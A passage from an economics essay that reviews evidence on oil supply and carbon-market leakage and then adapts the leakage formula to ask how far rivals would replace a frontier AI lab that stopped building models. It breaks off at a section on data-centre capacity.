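Oil companies can also respond to a higher price by looking for more oil, which takes longer than drilling a known field. In *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues measured this response using 84 changes in production taxes between 2000 and 2019, 54 increases and 30 cuts. A production tax lowers the price a company receives for each barrel. The researchers compared a company's activity where the tax changed with its activity elsewhere in the same year. The average change was about five percentage points, and most lasted, so companies faced a more durable shift than in 2026.

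On average, raising the tax by one percentage point reduced spending on exploration by 2.6 percent and the amount of oil discovered by about 4.3 percent. The drop in exploration was 2.2 percent in the first five years, rising to 4.1 percent after that, and discoveries eventually fell by 8.9 percent. Output from existing conventional fields did not change. A 1 percent rise in the after-tax price increased exploration by about 2 percent, a somewhat stronger response than Newell and Prest found for drilling. Ahlvik and colleagues suggest that companies react more to taxes because taxes last, but that a policy everyone believed to be permanent could produce a different response.

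The results for shale and other unconventional oil are harder to accept. Each extra dollar of after-tax price raised output from already discovered fields by about 8 percent. At $65 a barrel, that implies an elasticity of nearly 5, far above any other estimate here. Part of the difference arises because the data are annual and companies can still drill new wells in an existing shale field, so the figure includes drilling that the 2026 test was too short to capture. But the figure comes from only 863 observations, compared with 21,555 for conventional fields, and it is about three times Newell and Prest's estimate for drilling alone.

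The researchers also found no sign that companies moved exploration from countries that raised taxes to countries that hadn't. Leakage could still have occurred, because their method cancels out anything that affects a whole region in the same year, including a change in the world oil price, the main route for leakage. To estimate leakage, they used records of 26,740 fields to model the world market up to 2100.

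In that model, the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, raise their production taxes by 20 percentage points while other countries do nothing. Producers elsewhere replace 16 to 37 percent of the OECD's production cut in the first five years. By the end of the century they replace 58 to 82 percent, because the higher price has led them to find and develop new fields. The lower figure in each range assumes a demand elasticity of −0.5 and the higher one −0.2. Solving the formula for supply elasticity outside the OECD gives only about 0.1 in the early years and 0.7 to 0.9 by 2100. These values are rough because the cut is large. If the model's shale response is too strong, early leakage would be even lower, because at first only unconventional fields can adjust their output.

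### Leakage estimates for Norway and the United States

Norway produces about 2 percent of the world's oil and uses less than 0.3 percent. Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, asked whether Norway could reduce world emissions more cheaply by burning less oil or by extracting less. They were studying permanent cuts, so they used long-run elasticities from the literature of 0.5 for producers outside OPEC and −0.5 for buyers.

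With those values the simple formula gives a leakage rate of 50 percent. Their model gives 51 percent if OPEC behaves like any other producer, and 55 percent if it sets its output to maximise its own income. In that second case, the effect of leaving 100 units of carbon in Norwegian fields breaks down as follows:

- Other oil producers replace 55 units.
- Buyers who give up oil burn more coal and gas, which adds 9 units.
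- Norway avoids 3 units of emissions from pumping the oil, but producers elsewhere add 4 units by extracting more fuel.
- World emissions fall by 35 units.

The 55 percent for oil almost matches Fell and colleagues' 56 percent, but this is partly a coincidence, because the Norwegian study assumes stronger responses from both producers and buyers. If buyers responded only as much as Fell and colleagues assume, the formula would give about 60 percent. The Norwegian saving of 35 percent is lower than Fell and colleagues' 43 percent for an average barrel mainly because it counts the switch to coal and gas. Despite the low saving per barrel, Fæhn and colleagues conclude that Norway should get about two thirds of its emissions cut from extracting less oil, because some of its ageing fields earn so little that closing them costs almost nothing.

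Estimates for the United States vary much more. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) studied what would happen if the government stopped issuing oil, gas and coal leases on federal land and stopped renewing those not yet producing. DeSmog's *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels* (2018) quotes their estimate that this would cut world emissions by 280 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2030. But SEI's *Phasing out U.S. federal fossil fuel leases could yield real climate benefits* gives a net saving of as little as 4 million tons if the United States and other countries do little else about climate change, because other sources of fossil fuel would replace most of the lost output.

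Climate policy can reduce leakage by giving buyers alternatives to oil and by discouraging companies from opening fields in a market they expect to shrink. So the leakage rate for a lease ban depends partly on what other governments do, and an estimate made under one set of policies may not hold under another.

A lease ban also takes effect slowly. According to SEI, coal mining on federal land would continue for at least two more decades under existing leases. Competitors would have those decades to explore and drill, so long-run elasticities suit a lease ban better than they suit the sudden closure of a field.

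| Cut in supply | Period | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Leakage through the oil market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An oil field closes (Fell and colleagues) | Long run | 0.42 | −0.33 | 56% |
| Norway extracts less oil (Fæhn and colleagues) | Long run | 0.5 | −0.5 | 51–55% |
| OECD countries raise production taxes (Ahlvik and colleagues) | First five years | about 0.1 (implied) | −0.5 to −0.2 | 16–37% |
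| OECD countries raise production taxes (Ahlvik and colleagues) | By 2100 | 0.7–0.9 (implied) | −0.5 to −0.2 | 58–82% |

The choice of demand elasticity accounts for about 20 percentage points of the spread within each OECD estimate, and the choice of period accounts for more than 40. The later figures matter most for the climate because warming depends on total emissions over time, but any leakage rate is incomplete unless it states the period it covers. Otherwise, a government that raised its oil taxes could cite 16 percent as evidence that the policy works, while its opponents cite 82 percent from the same model as evidence that it doesn't.

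## Predicted leakage compared with leakage measured afterwards

The estimates for OECD oil taxes run to 2100, so nobody can check them yet. They are *ex ante estimates*, predictions made before a policy or event, usually with a model. An *ex post estimate* is measured afterwards from what producers or buyers did. Economists have many ex post estimates for carbon prices, because governments have charged them for two decades. In a carbon market, a government issues a limited number of permits, and companies must hand in one for every ton they emit. They can buy and sell permits, so emitting a ton costs them the price of a permit. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005, and by 2025 there were 38 such markets, covering about 23 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

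Most predictions for these markets showed some emissions moving elsewhere, often equal to a quarter or more of the cut. Many of the later measurements showed almost none. The models may overstate leakage, but low permit prices, free permits and short study periods also account for some of the difference. The two methods also don't measure quite the same thing.

### Predicting leakage with a model of the world economy

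Many predictions come from computable general equilibrium models. Modellers divide the world into regions and each region into industries. They write equations for what each industry buys and how households spend their income, and set the parameters so that the model reproduces the trade and output of a past year. They then add a carbon price in one region, and a computer finds the new prices at which supply equals demand in every market and calculates the resulting emissions in each region.

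The result depends heavily on how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods, which economists call the Armington elasticity. Suppose a carbon price makes European steel 10 percent more expensive than imported steel. If the elasticity is 1, the amount of European steel buyers choose for each ton of imported steel falls by about 9 percent. If it is 4, it falls by about 32 percent. The result also depends on the supply elasticity of fossil fuels.

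In a carbon market, leakage also depends on who else joins. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) describes a 2015 simulation in which European climate policy caused 28 percent leakage through lost competitiveness. When China joined the policy in the simulation, the rate fell to 3 percent, because Chinese factories would otherwise have taken much of the business. Another simulation from the same year gave 45 percent for California's carbon market, mostly from electricity generated in neighbouring states and much less from cheaper fuel.

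Chen and colleagues collected 217 such estimates from 25 studies. They ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent. Adding another 10 percent of world emissions to the market lowered the predicted rate by about 4.7 percentage points. Measures against leakage, such as charging importers for the carbon in their goods, lowered it by about 9 points. The average is a rough guide at best, because the reviewers screened the ex post studies for bias but had no standard way to do so for simulations, so a poor model counts as much as a good one.

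### Multinational companies in the European carbon market

Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for leakage where they thought it was most likely, because a company that already has factories inside and outside Europe can shift production without paying to set up in a new country. They used a survey by the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects emissions data for investors. The survey shows how much each company emits in each part of the world. Their sample covered 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, and 261 of them owned at least one site in the European carbon market.

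The other 861 companies served as the comparison group. The European market covers only plants above a certain size, so two companies in the same industry can both operate in Europe while only one needs permits. The researchers compared how the two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. The effect of an event that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out.

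One study tracked Europe's share of each company's worldwide emissions. If the carbon market had driven emissions abroad, that share should have fallen faster among regulated companies than among unregulated ones. In four versions of the comparison, each with a different selection of companies, the gap between the two groups ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 percentage points a year and was never distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for manufacturers and for industries that the European Commission considered most at risk of leakage. Companies with operations in countries with weak climate policy showed no clear leakage either.

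A study can also find no leakage because its data are too noisy to detect it. The researchers therefore calculated the largest shift of emissions abroad that their data could not rule out, which was about 14 percent of the regulated companies' reductions in Europe. But they divided by the whole fall in those companies' European emissions, and the denominator of a leakage rate should include only the part that the policy caused. If the 2008 recession caused some of the fall, the highest leakage rate consistent with the data is above 14 percent.

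Their figures in tons allow for more leakage. Relative to the comparison group, regulated companies cut their European emissions by an average of 0.52 million tons a year, about 8.7 percent. Their emissions outside Europe rose by 0.11 million tons. Dividing the second number by the first gives a leakage rate of 21 percent, and the other three versions give between 6 and 20 percent. The increase outside Europe could easily be zero, or almost as large as the European cut. The groups were also very different in size, with regulated companies emitting about 80 times as much in Europe as unregulated ones.

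The unchanged European share is a little puzzling, because even without leakage, a company with half its emissions in Europe that cut those by 8.7 percent and changed nothing elsewhere would see the share fall by about 2 percentage points. Perhaps a few very large emitters made most of the cuts, which would count heavily in tons but not in an average that weights every company equally.

The researchers think that many companies cut emissions everywhere. In their model, emissions move abroad only if a company can shift production between its sites more easily than its customers can give up its product. If a French plant makes parts for a Brazilian one, a carbon price in France makes the finished product more expensive, so the company sells less and emits less in both countries. A company might also develop cleaner equipment for its European plants and then install it elsewhere. Consistent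 with this, they found that emissions outside Europe tended to fall when the permit price was high, although those estimates are imprecise.

### Measurements from many studies

Other studies of the European market's early years mostly agree. Verde (2020) surveyed them in *The impact of the EU emissions trading system on competitiveness* and found no evidence of significant leakage. He warned that most of the data came from 2005 to 2012 and that very few researchers had looked at long-term effects on investment. In an earlier version, he wrote that the few studies that found more foreign investment in certain regulated sectors deserved special attention.

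Caron (2022), in *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage*, combined simulations with ex post studies and put economy-wide leakage at 10 to 30 percent on average, with some sectors much more severely affected. He summed this up as "some, but not too much" and argued that it does not justify opposing climate policy. One reason he gave is that transport costs and other trade barriers are generally large compared with the differences in energy prices that climate policy creates.

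Chen and colleagues pooled the ex post studies separately for each route by which emissions could move:

| Route | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between American states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Transfers between sites of one company | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment outside the market | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

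These numbers are changes in trade, generation or investment, not leakage rates. Only the effect on investment is clearly above zero. The investment studies mostly count new subsidiaries or money invested abroad, and a new subsidiary may emit a lot or very little.

The electricity figure combines two increases in generation outside the carbon markets. Generation from coal rose by a small but statistically significant 0.05, and generation from other fuels, mostly gas, rose by 0.39, with a wide margin of error. Power companies in the north-eastern states that belong to the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for electricity, bought more power from gas plants just outside it. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so when this power replaces coal power, the leakage in emissions is smaller than the leakage in electricity. American gas prices also fell during these years, and one of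 the reviewed studies attributes the switch to gas more to lower prices than to the carbon market.

Reviewers can also read the same result differently. Chen and colleagues list a study of German multinationals among those that found investment moving abroad. Nicolas Koch, who co-wrote the study, says in Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* that the carbon market caused no increase in investment outside the EU for the vast majority of companies. The study found an increase only in a small group of companies that can move easily because they need little expensive equipment.

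### Why a small effect on trade can mean high leakage

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, Misch and Wingender (2021) give two reasons why the earlier findings of no leakage may be misleading. First, carbon prices had been low and had changed little, so their effects were hard to estimate. Second, most studies measured only changes in trade, without comparing them with the fall in emissions at home. Leakage is a ratio, so a small change in trade can mean high leakage if emissions at home also changed very little.

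The same paper gives figures for Germany, which emitted about 456 million tons of carbon dioxide a year and imported goods whose production abroad emitted 217 million tons. Suppose a carbon price cut German emissions by 10 percent, or 46 million tons, and raised the carbon in imports by 3 percent, the average trade effect in the table. The extra 6.5 million tons abroad would mean 14 percent leakage. With a 9 percent rise, the top of the confidence interval, leakage would be 43 percent. If German emissions had fallen by only 2 percent, even the 3 percent rise would mean about 71 percent leakage. So a trade effect too small to distinguish from zero is compatible with most of the leakage rates that modellers predict.

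Carbon price data are scarce, so Misch and Wingender used energy prices, which taxes push up or down in a similar way and which vary far more. In 2015, for example, the average energy price was $677 per ton of oil equivalent in Sweden and $275 in the United States. They studied 21 industries in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015. Their method removes anything that affected a whole country or a whole industry in a given year, leaving the cases where energy became more expensive for one industry in one country. A 1 percent rise in the energy price reduced an industry's emissions by 0.52 percent and the carbon in its exports by 0.32 percent. The effect on imports was close to zero.

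They then calculated each country's leakage rate as follows:

L = (carbon lost from exports + carbon added to imports) / fall in domestic emissions

For Germany, a 1 percent rise in energy prices cuts domestic emissions by 2.38 million tons. The carbon in exports falls by 0.49 million tons and the carbon in imports rises by 0.03 million, so leakage is 22 percent. The average across all countries is 25 percent, close to the average from simulations. The rate is 7 percent for the United States and 38 percent for Austria, because a small country that trades a lot has more production to lose to its neighbours.

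The calculation assumes that foreign buyers consume as much carbon as before, so when Germany exports less steel, producers elsewhere make up all the missing carbon. If foreign buyers used less steel because it became more expensive, leakage would be lower. The calculation also ignores the fall in world fuel prices, which would raise leakage. It counts production that moves from Austria to Germany as leakage, although both countries belong to the same carbon market. Treating 15 western European countries as one bloc gives a leakage rate of 15 percent.

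### Why predictions and measurements differ

The European carbon price was low for most of the period that researchers have studied. It fell from €24 a ton in 2008 to €4 in 2013. A blast furnace emits roughly two tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of steel. At €4, even a company that paid for all its permits would have spent only about €8 more per ton of steel, and few companies would move a steelworks to avoid that.

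But a low carbon price does not necessarily mean a low leakage rate, because it reduces both the cut in emissions and the amount that moves, and the ratio between them may stay the same. In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, the carbon price made almost no difference to the leakage rate. A low price matters more when moving has a large fixed cost, because companies then stay put until the price passes some threshold. In China's trial carbon markets, permits cost only about $5 a ton on average, but researchers found companies investing outside the markets and shifting emissions to unregulated sister companies.

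Free permits for industries at risk of leaving are another reason measured leakage can be lower than predicted. A company with free permits still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use. But its total costs rise much less than if it had to buy every permit, and it generally loses the free ones if it closes its plant. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest that this may be why they found no leakage. If so, the free permits prevented leakage, and a model that left them out could be right about what would have happened without them. The EU is now phasing out the free permits and, from 2026, phasing in a charge on the carbon in imports such as steel and cement, so studies of this period will test a different kind of protection.

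Moving is also expensive and slow. Koch thinks the German study found the smallest effect in energy-intensive industries because their plants cost so much to replace. A company that has just rebuilt a furnace will keep using it for many years, but it may build the next one abroad. Eight years of data may not show whether a company has decided to stay or only postponed moving. In the OECD simulation of oil taxes, leakage was likewise far lower in the first five years than by 2100.

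Slow investment can also make the predictions too low. Many simulations assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out leakage through investment, the route for which Chen and colleagues found the clearest evidence.

Comparing regulated with unregulated companies cannot reveal leakage through fuel prices, because a lower world price affects both groups and its effect cancels out. Simulations include this route, so part of the gap between predicted and measured leakage would remain even if both methods worked perfectly.

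Electricity is the best test of the models because power can flow from a neighbouring state over existing lines as soon as it becomes cheaper. The predictions and measurements are fairly consistent. The simulation for California predicted 45 percent leakage, another of the switch from coal to gas predicted 42 percent, and studies done afterwards generally found that generation increased outside the markets. The 42 percent figure may be too low because, according to the same study, American coal displaced by gas was going abroad and total leakage could exceed 100 percent.

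The claim that models overstate leakage is therefore most plausible for manufactured goods in the first decade of the European carbon market. Even there, the measurements are too imprecise to rule out the 10 to 30 percent leakage that Caron reports.

### Signs of more leakage in recent studies

Several newer studies find leakage that the earlier ones missed. Wang and Kuusi (2024), in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, used newer OECD data on the carbon contained in traded goods. They found that the EU's carbon market had raised the carbon content of the EU's imports and lowered that of its exports. The total carbon in the EU's trade rose moderately.

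*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) found that multinational companies with subsidiaries in Africa increased their emissions there when their European operations faced higher carbon prices. These companies also invested less in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed the same, which suggests that they moved projects rather than cancelled them. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no such shift within companies, but they may have missed it because they combined all emissions outside Europe. Africa accounts for a small part of that total, so an increase there could easily have gone unnoticed.

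Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023), in *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, used emissions data from 2005 to 2018, ending four years later than the multinational study. They estimate that the carbon market cut emissions in the EU by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year, and that emissions from the same industries rose elsewhere, which they interpret as leakage. But steel and cement production could also have grown because Asian countries were building so quickly, and it's hard to separate that growth from production that left Europe. They also pooled all the years, so their result doesn't show whether leakage increased after 2015.

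The evidence on prices is more informative about the future. *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* reports that regulated companies in the EU produced more when they bought carbon-intensive materials from outside the EU instead of inside it. For foreign-owned companies, this advantage grew as the permit price rose, as one would expect if low prices had kept leakage down in the early years. These data end in 2016, before most of the recent rise in permit prices.

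*The Effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on Emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) compares regulated plants with unregulated plants of similar size in the same industry from 2008 to 2023, but it estimates how far the market cut emissions rather than leakage. The same comparison could show whether production moved to smaller, unregulated plants within Europe, though not whether it moved abroad.

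### Applying this evidence to withheld fuel

Most of these studies measure demand-side leakage, not how other producers react when one withholds fuel. The 10 to 30 percent from Caron's review therefore isn't a correction to the 56 percent that Fell and colleagues estimated for oil.

The evidence on timing is more useful. Emissions moved readily where neighbouring power stations had spare capacity, but slowly where companies first had to build a factory. Oil producers were also slow to respond after the Iran war began, and new shale wells replaced almost none of the missing oil.

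The European studies could also compare regulated companies with similar companies that needed no permits. A comparison group is much harder to find when a producer withholds oil, because a closure raises the world price for every other producer. Researchers studying an AI developer that cancelled a leading model would have the same problem, since all its main rivals would learn of the cancellation and could change their plans in response. A national law that made AI development more expensive would be easier to study, because researchers could compare developers that the law covered with those it didn't.

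## Rewriting the formula for an AI developer

The leakage formula for oil uses a quantity (barrels), a price (dollars per barrel) and a group of other producers (every other company with a well). AI has no agreed equivalent for any of the three, and the choice of quantity alone can move the replacement rate from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

### What to count instead of barrels

Model use is the closest match. Developers sell access to their models by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, and tokens from different companies can be added up like barrels of oil. If a lab shut down and rivals took over 90 percent of its customers' requests, the replacement rate would be 90 percent. This measure suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud.

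Computing used in training is also easy to add up, but it is an input to capability. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a rival might match a cancelled model with half the calculations. Counting calculations would then give a replacement rate of 50 percent, even though the rival's model was just as capable.

When people say that someone else will build it, they usually mean that someone else will reach the same capability. Researchers can score capability with benchmarks, but scores can't be added up like barrels of oil. If two labs each have a model that scores 50 and one withdraws its model, the best score in the world is still 50. If a lab instead cancels a model that would have scored 60, the world loses 10 points, and if a rival reaches 58 within a year, the one-year replacement rate is 80 percent. The rest of the loss is replacement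 delay, which lasts until somebody reaches 60. This calculation assumes that going from 50 to 52 matters as much as going from 58 to 60, which benchmark designers don't guarantee.

### Prices and the other producers

Only model use has a price that economists can look up. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices and token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. In 2025 its users paid on average about $1 per million tokens they sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens the model produced. The sample is small, since Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market.

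AI models have no single price as crude oil does. Models with about the same benchmark score can differ in price by a factor of up to 100. Developers of closed models, which only they and their chosen partners can run, also kept the price of each model constant throughout its life. Constant prices fit the formula poorly, because it relies on a rising price to bring in other producers and put off some buyers. If a lab closed and its rivals left their prices alone, its customers could move to a rival at the rival's existing price, and nobody would give up using AI because of the cost. Replacement would be nearly complete among customers who found a rival's model acceptable. Once rivals no longer had enough chips to serve the new customers, they would have to raise prices or turn requests away.

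Demirer and colleagues estimated a partial counterpart to the demand elasticity. They found that when a company serving a model raised its price by 1 percent, use of the model through that company fell by slightly more than 1 percent. They relied mainly on day-to-day price differences between companies serving the same model, so many of the lost customers may have bought the identical model elsewhere. The formula requires the response of all buyers to a rise in all prices, which must be weaker, so using their estimate would make replacement look too low. For example, with oil's supply elasticity of 0.42, a demand elasticity of −1.1 gives leakage of 28 percent, half the rate given by oil's own demand elasticity.

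The supply elasticity is harder to find. Demirer and colleagues estimate how buyers respond to prices, but their data do not show how much more rivals would offer if prices rose. The number of possible replacements also depends on the capability. Between January and December 2025, the number of model developers on OpenRouter grew from 43 to 85, mostly because of newcomers that published their models for anyone to run. But at the end of the year, 90 percent of tokens went to models that scored below about 0.6 on an index where the best scored above 0.7. Far more companies could replace a model that handles ordinary requests than one at the top of the index.

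At the frontier there is no price, because the first model to reach a given capability isn't sold by the unit. A rival deciding whether to build that model weighs future revenue, what investors will fund, and whether it can get the chips and staff.

### A lab also buys

An oil company that closes a field mostly affects one market, but an AI lab that exits affects two. Its rivals can serve its former customers and use the chips, labour and capital it no longer buys. Norway is in a similar position because it both extracts and burns oil, so Fæhn and colleagues had to calculate leakage separately for extraction and consumption.

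The supply and demand steps that gave the leakage rate for oil also apply to AI inputs such as chips. Suppose a lab stops buying q chips in a market that sells Q chips a year. At the old price, chip makers have q chips left over. The price falls by a fraction x, and the surplus disappears as other buyers buy more and chip makers produce less. The absolute value of the demand elasticity is |ε|.

- Other buyers take |ε| × x × Q more chips.
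- Chip makers produce η × x × Q fewer.
- Added together, these must equal the leftover chips, so q = (η + |ε|) × x × Q.

Dividing what other buyers take by q gives the share of the lab's chips that they reuse:

M = |ε| / (η + |ε|)

Both elasticities describe changes as a percentage of the whole market, including the part the lab used to buy. For example, if the other buyers account for 80 percent of purchases and each would buy 5 percent more after a 10 percent price cut, their extra purchases equal 4 percent of the whole market. The elasticity to use is then 0.4, rather than each buyer's own elasticity of 0.5. The difference hardly matters for oil fields because each is a tiny part of world supply, but a large lab may buy a substantial part of the most advanced chips.

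M is the input reuse share if frontier labs are the only buyers. But banks, governments and cloud companies also want chips and may not train frontier models, so the numerator should include only the frontier labs' response. With invented elasticities of 0.2 for supply and −0.8 for demand, other buyers take 80 percent of the freed chips. If half of that extra demand comes from frontier labs, the input reuse share is 40 percent.

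Inelastic supply has opposite effects in the two markets. In the market for models, it means that rivals can't expand much, so they replace little of what the missing lab would have supplied. When chip supply is inelastic, production hardly falls after the lab stops buying, and nearly all the chips it would have bought go to someone else. The table applies oil's demand elasticity of −0.33 to both markets, purely for illustration.

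| Supply elasticity | Share of lost output that rivals replace (L) | Share of freed inputs that others reuse (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 77% |
| 0.42 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |

The two columns add up to 100 percent only because both markets have the same elasticities here. Real elasticities will differ, but the columns will still move in opposite directions as supply becomes more responsive. Supply usually responds more as time passes, because companies can build factories and train staff. So reuse of inputs should be highest soon after a lab leaves, and replacement through the market for models should grow over the years.

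*Partners, Not Rivals* (Prest, 2022) shows that if a country cuts its production and its use of oil by the same number of barrels, the world price doesn't change. Producers elsewhere then have no reason to pump more and buyers elsewhere have no reason to burn more, so there is no leakage. The two cuts offset each other because they fall in the same market. But a lab that exits reduces the supply of models and the demand for chips, which are separate markets. Rivals can then charge more for models and pay less for chips, and both changes encourage them to expand.

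### Drilling rigs that move

Economists have measured a similar effect for oil rigs. Oil companies rent the floating rigs that drill in deep water, for about $360,000 a day on average and typically for six months, and a rig's owner can have it towed from the Gulf of Mexico to the North Sea. If one country restricts drilling, its rigs become available elsewhere at a lower price, and companies there drill wells they would otherwise have skipped.

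In *Supply-Side Climate Policies and Capital Reallocation*, Vreugdenhil built a model of this market from rig contracts and movements between 2008 and July 2015, then simulated a ban on the most complex wells, about the top third worldwide. When only the United States imposed the ban, emissions from its deepwater oil fell by 21 percent. But for each ton cut, rigs that switched to simpler American wells added 0.11 tons and rigs that moved abroad added 0.26 tons, which together cancelled about 37 percent of the reduction. The cancelled share was 17 percent when Europe, Australia and South America joined the ban, and 11 percent when the whole world did, because rigs could still switch to simpler wells.

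Deepwater rigs are highly mobile, and no owner scrapped one in any of the simulations. Vreugdenhil left out new rigs because they take several years to build, so the supply of rigs was fixed and the formula for M would give a reuse share of 100 percent. Yet the reused rigs replaced only 37 percent of the lost emissions, mainly for two reasons. A rig built for complex wells gains little from its advanced equipment on a simple one, and simple wells produce less oil. Rigs were also fairly plentiful compared with wells worth drilling, so an arriving rig sometimes took work from rigs already in the region instead of adding to it. When Vreugdenhil treated all rigs and all wells as identical, the loss under the American ban rose to 74 percent.

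The formula for M also treats every unit of an input as interchangeable. But a rival may run different software on different chips, and a researcher who changes employer may spend months learning new tools. The second reason is less comforting. If chips or experienced researchers are scarcer than rigs were, each one that moves is more likely to add to rivals' output.

### Putting the two markets together

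Reusing a lab's chips is only a step towards replacing its models. Let m be the output that rivals can produce from the freed inputs at the old price, as a share of what the lab gave up. Rivals fill that part of the gap first. The rest raises the price, and rivals replace a fraction L of it. The replacement rate R is:

R = m + L × (1 − m)

Combining the rig study with the leakage rate for oil gives an idea of the size of the effect. Rigs that move replace 37 percent of the lost oil. If other producers then replace 56 percent of the remainder because the price is higher, total replacement is 72 percent. An estimate based on the oil price alone would miss 16 percentage points of that.

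In an invented AI example, rivals take 80 percent of a lab's inputs but get only half as much out of each one as the lab did, so m is 40 percent. If L is 50 percent, the replacement rate is 70 percent. If the lab cancelled its model but kept its chips and staff for safety research, m would be zero and the rate would drop to 50 percent. Without revenue from the model, the lab couldn't do that for long unless its investors agreed.

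The formula can overstate replacement when inputs are scarce. Rivals that want to expand because models sell for more need chips, which may be the same ones the lab released. Counting those chips in both m and L makes the estimated response too large. R can also exceed 100 percent, which can't happen in the simple oil formula. If a struggling lab wastes most of its computing and a more skilled rival takes over that computing, the rival might build more with it than the lab would have.

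### When leaving makes things worse

For oil, the change in emissions depends on leakage and on how dirty the replacement barrels are. The equivalent for AI uses risk intensity, the expected harm per unit of capability, written r:

change in risk = −r(lab) + r(rivals) × R

The lab's exit removes the harm from the units it would have produced, but rivals replace a fraction R of those units at their own risk intensity. Total risk rises only if R is greater than r(lab) / r(rivals). If the lab is half as risky as its rivals, leaving makes things worse only when the replacement rate is above 50 percent. If it is equally risky, the rate would have to be above 100 percent.

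The numbers in this table are invented. They give the change in risk for each unit the lab forgoes, with the rivals' risk intensity set to 100.

| Lab's risk intensity | Replacement rate above which exit raises risk | Change if 40% is replaced | Change if 80% is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | +15 | +55 |
| 50 | 50% | −10 | +30 |
| 75 | 75% | −35 | +5 |
| 100 | 100% | −60 | −20 |

The online debate about Anthropic included a guess that the company does about three quarters as much harm per dollar as an average AI company. That guess belongs in the third row.

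The safety argument for building therefore depends on both the replacement rate and how dangerous the rivals' work would be compared with the lab's own. A lab that is no safer than its rivals and expects them to replace 95 percent of its work would still reduce total risk by leaving, though only by 5 percent of its own contribution. It might reasonably say that leaving achieves little, and weigh that against the benefits of its products, but it can't claim that staying makes the world safer. To make that claim, a company that says "someone else will build it" also has to explain why the other developer would be more dangerous.

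Prest, Fell and colleagues rearrange their emissions formula for oil in a way that separates the halves:

change in risk = −r(lab) × (1 − R) + (r(rivals) − r(lab)) × R

The first term is the gain from having less frontier AI in total, and the second is the loss from having a riskier company build the rest. For a lab with a risk intensity of 50 and a replacement rate of 80 percent, the first term is −10 and the second is +40. When the lab and its rivals are equally risky, the second term is zero.

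The risk intensity of rivals is an average over the companies that would expand, weighted by how much each would add. Suppose one rival has a risk intensity of 40 and another 120. If the riskier one supplies three quarters of the replacement, the average is 100, and a lab with a risk intensity of 50 needs a replacement rate above 50 percent to justify staying. If the safer one supplies three quarters, the average is 60, and the threshold rises to 83 percent. The most reckless company in the industry may have neither the chips nor the customers to grow, so pointing to it is not enough to justify staying.

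Nobody has data on AI developers' risk intensity comparable to the measurements for 586 oil and gas fields, and even the ranking of companies is disputed. In oil, the differences turned out to be small because about three quarters of the emissions come from using the fuel, whoever extracted it. The same could be true of AI if most of the danger comes from what any model of a given capability allows people to do. Careful and careless developers would then have similar risk intensities, and the threshold would be close to 100 percent. If the danger comes mainly from how a developer trains, tests and guards its models, the differences could be much larger than in oil. So people who agree on the replacement rate can still disagree about whether to build.

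### Effects outside the formula

The formula treats each rival's risk intensity as fixed, but a lab's presence may change it. Rivals might copy the lab's safety practices, as Amodei says they have copied Anthropic's, or cut their testing short to keep up. Such effects apply to everything the rivals build, so a small change in their risk intensity can outweigh the effect of replacement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab contributes 100 units at a risk intensity of 50, and rivals contribute 400 units at 100. If the lab exits and rivals replace 40 percent of its units, the exit removes 5,000 units of risk and the replacement adds 4,000, a net fall of 1,000. If rivals also become 10 percent riskier because nobody sets them a good example, their 440 units add 4,400 more, and total risk rises by 3,400. If they become 10 percent safer because they are under less pressure to release quickly,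 total risk falls by 5,400. The difference between these two outcomes, 8,800, is nearly nine times the net effect of replacement.

Adding up units also makes little sense for a danger that depends on who first builds a particular system. The elasticities describe small changes, whereas losing one of a handful of frontier labs would be a large change. Any estimate would soon be out of date. Prest, Fell and colleagues suggest updating oil elasticities at least every five years, but the price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

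A pause agreed among AI labs could also increase the temptation to break it. Asheim and Harstad describe this problem for climate treaties in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*. When members only cut their fuel use, the price falls, and a country gains more by breaking the treaty and buying the cheaper fuel. They conclude that a treaty is hardest to undermine when it limits both supply and demand. Similarly, if labs in a pause stopped buying chips, chips would become cheaper, and a lab that broke the agreement could train its next model for less than before the pause.

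## Computing capacity that a lab gives up

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. If either lab gave up capacity, the chips would still belong to a cloud company that wanted to rent them out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

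### A data centre that lost its tenant

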